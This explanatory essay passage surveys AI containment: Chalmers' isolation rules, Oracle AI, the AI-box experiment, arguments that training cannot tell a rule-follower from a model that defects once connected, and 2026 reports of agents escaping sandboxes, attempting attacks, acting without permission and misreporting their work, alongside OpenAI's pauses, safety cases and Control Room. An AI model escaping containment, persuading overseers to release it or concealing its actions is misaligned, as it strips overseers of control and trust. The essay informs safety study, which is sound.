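The philosopher David Chalmers considered much stricter isolation. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), an account of a talk he gave, lists his four rules: creating AI in simulated worlds, giving it no way out, giving it no input from outside, and going slowly. People could watch the simulation, but the systems inside must not be able to tell how people reacted, because they could learn from those reactions how to manipulate people.

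Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined whether disconnection could contain systems more intelligent than people. Blocking all information from leaving such a system would make it useless, because people have to observe it to benefit from it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. A system that can talk to its observers might also persuade them to give it access to the outside world, for example by promising to cure diseases if they do.

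A disconnected system may not need conversation to get itself released. Chalmers argues that a system far more intelligent than people could learn human psychology from human texts, then behave in whatever way would lead its observers to release it. He therefore concludes that developers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. Even then, the system might learn something about the designers of its simulated world from how they built it.

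By this standard, a large language model isn't isolated even if it never has a network connection, because developers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing. To meet the standard, they would have to withhold that writing, as Cannell proposed, and the model would lose most of what makes it useful.

Chalmers thinks a vastly superhuman system would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. Nobody has built such a system, so his prediction rests on an argument rather than a test. He expects isolation to work better with early systems and advises developers to start them in virtual worlds, even though the method isn't foolproof.

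A system can't improve faster than its computers allow. In the locked room, one server limits the model to 5,400 exercises a day. A thousand such servers could at best get through the whole month's practice in 43 minutes, so the computing power inside the room matters as much as the connection to the outside.

Isolation also gives people time to examine a system before deciding whether to give it more access. Chalmers suggests removing the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication. If the developers don't like what they find, they could leave the system isolated or slow the simulation down. He is more reluctant to recommend switching the simulation off, which he says would be a form of genocide if the systems inside were conscious.

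### Systems that only answer questions

A less extreme proposal is to let a system answer questions but do nothing else. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls this an Oracle AI and examines several ways of controlling one. It concludes that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. The Alignment Forum lists methods from this paper and from Roman Yampolskiy's work on the same problem, including physical isolation, limits on what goes in and out, and regular resets of the system's memory.

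A limit on a system's answers can be very tight. If an engineer may ask only yes-or-no questions, each answer carries at most one bit, so ten answers can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages. Ten bits are far too few to describe a new medicine or contain a working copy of the system. But the limit also removes most of the help the system could give.

Short answers can still do a lot of harm. If the engineer asks whether a bridge can carry 40 tonnes and the system wrongly answers yes, that single bit could lead to a collapse. The number of bits limits how many different answers a system can give, but the damage depends on how much people trust the answer and whether they check it.

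Memory resets have a similar drawback. They make it harder for a system to carry a plan from one conversation to the next, but they also erase useful notes about earlier work. They don't remove anything from the weights, so a tendency that came from training would remain after every reset.

### When people act for the system

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* (If Anyone Builds It), Soares and Yudkowsky extend this argument to every useful system. They accept that developers could make an AI system safe by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but they argue that such a system would be useless because it couldn't affect anything outside.

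Soares and Yudkowsky then imagine that the system is allowed to talk to one person, Alice, who wants it to invent new technology. If the inventions are beyond what people could design, Alice will have to follow instructions that she doesn't fully understand. She will order parts and build devices, so the system will affect the world through her without an internet connection. They conclude that making the system useful in this way gives up the safety that isolation provided.

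In this argument, Alice willingly follows the system's instructions, so the system doesn't need to manipulate her. But manipulation is a further risk, which Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate with the AI-box experiment. In a text conversation, one person plays an AI system and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky played the AI in five games of at least two hours each, and Justin Corwin played it in 26 games with no time limit. Both persuaded many, but not all, of their gatekeepers.

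The games are good evidence that a person who intends to keep a system isolated can change their mind, but weaker evidence about a real installation. Yudkowsky's conversations are unpublished, so nobody can study why the gatekeepers gave in, and the gatekeepers had little to lose (in one game, $20). A laboratory could also require several people to approve a release, although a system more persuasive than any human player might convince all of them.

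The argument about Alice is most convincing when nobody can check the output. If a disconnected system like AlphaProof produces a formal proof, a separate checker can verify it without anyone trusting the system. Checking a new drug or a large program for every possible harmful effect is much harder. Usefulness and safety therefore conflict less when outputs are easier to check, and a developer could release only the kinds that people know how to check.

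Soares and Yudkowsky also predict that companies won't isolate their systems, because connected systems make more money and a cautious company would lose to a more reckless one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly contradicts this. It describes frontier training with no live internet access, but it also describes Codex, a product that customers use on their own computers. OpenAI's business still depends on giving finished models access to people's work.

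### What isolation leaves to training

Ordinary pre-training is already isolated because it uses only stored text. In July 2021, tgb asked on LessWrong, in *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?*, how a system trained this way could later try to escape or deceive people, since it shouldn't have learned behaviour that training penalised or didn't reward.

In one reply, a user called jimrandomh said that isolating OpenAI's GPT-3 during training meant little, because it was trained only to predict text. Isolation would matter for more powerful systems that practised in other software, and those systems might also persuade people who read their training records.

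In another reply, Donald Hobson said that training scores only what a system does during training. Suppose one model always follows its developers' rules, and another follows them only while it has no internet access. If developers keep both disconnected for a million practice attempts, the models behave identically and earn identical scores, so the scores can't favour the reliable one.

This doesn't establish that training would produce the unreliable system. tgb questioned why a system would learn a strategy that never helped it during training. Charlie Steiner answered that complicated tasks reward a system for modelling the world, and that this model might include whether the system's actions can affect anything outside. Similarly, people used reasoning abilities that evolved for survival and reproduction to invent contraception. The analogy makes the risk plausible, but it gives little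 evidence of how often training would produce such a system.

Developers can test for the difference by making a disconnected environment look connected. This works only if the model can't tell it's being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends measuring how often models recognise tests and setting limits beyond which work must stop.

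Problems with a model's behaviour can also appear before release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes continued a task without asking for permission. Disconnecting such a model would limit what it could do without permission, but it wouldn't make the model honest.

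### What happened in 2026

In 2026, agents from more than one laboratory reached outside systems from training or test environments meant to restrict them. The best-known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had breached three companies during testing. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks.

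These incidents show that a system can be connected even when its developers meant to isolate it. We can't estimate from them how often isolation fails, because the reports don't give the total number of training and test runs. The incidents also happened in complicated environments where models could run programs, and isolation can fail in more ways there than on a computer with no network hardware.

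OpenAI had already reported a related problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. The company was internally using a model designed to work on a task for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

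In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the details. He accepts monitoring as one layer of protection, but not as a lasting solution for models that break restrictions to finish their tasks. He argues that if developers only fix each incident as it occurs, the models will keep the underlying tendency as they become more capable.

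After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced wider changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of programs that its models run and extended its monitoring.

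Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the models it covers. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. Staff then had up to another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. A model could therefore remain active for an hour after a problem was detected, even if everyone followed the rules.

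A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access during training. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, so disconnection didn't stop them from learning.

### A safety case for training

On 28 September, between the pause and the resumption, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, an organised argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases a long-term goal because more capable models may behave in ways that are hard to anticipate.

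The Indian Express describes three kinds of protection. Alignment training should make unwanted behaviour less likely, for example by correcting exercises that reward cheating. Containment should restrict what a model can reach, and developers should test it by having models try to find its weaknesses. Monitoring should detect misbehaviour during training and pause the run if nobody responds to an urgent alert.

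According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI also recommends a review in which a member of another team must write a report looking for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. The reviewers still work for the company that wants to train the model, so the quality of the process depends partly on whether they are willing to delay training.

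By November, OpenAI had connected this requirement to a system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and it can stop further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. The system makes stopping a model much faster, but a person or monitoring program still has to notice the problem and decide to stop the model.

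Combining several protections can reduce risk more than isolation alone. Suppose a barrier fails in 1 of every 100 attempts to get past it, and monitoring misses 1 in 10 of those failures. If the two are independent, 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds unnoticed. If the same fault disables both, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. OpenAI now says that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone for highly capable models, and it has teams of its strongest models test whether they can get past the barriers.

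Outside evaluators may find faults that a company's own staff miss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreement came as California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover what happens once employees or customers use a model and act on its answers.
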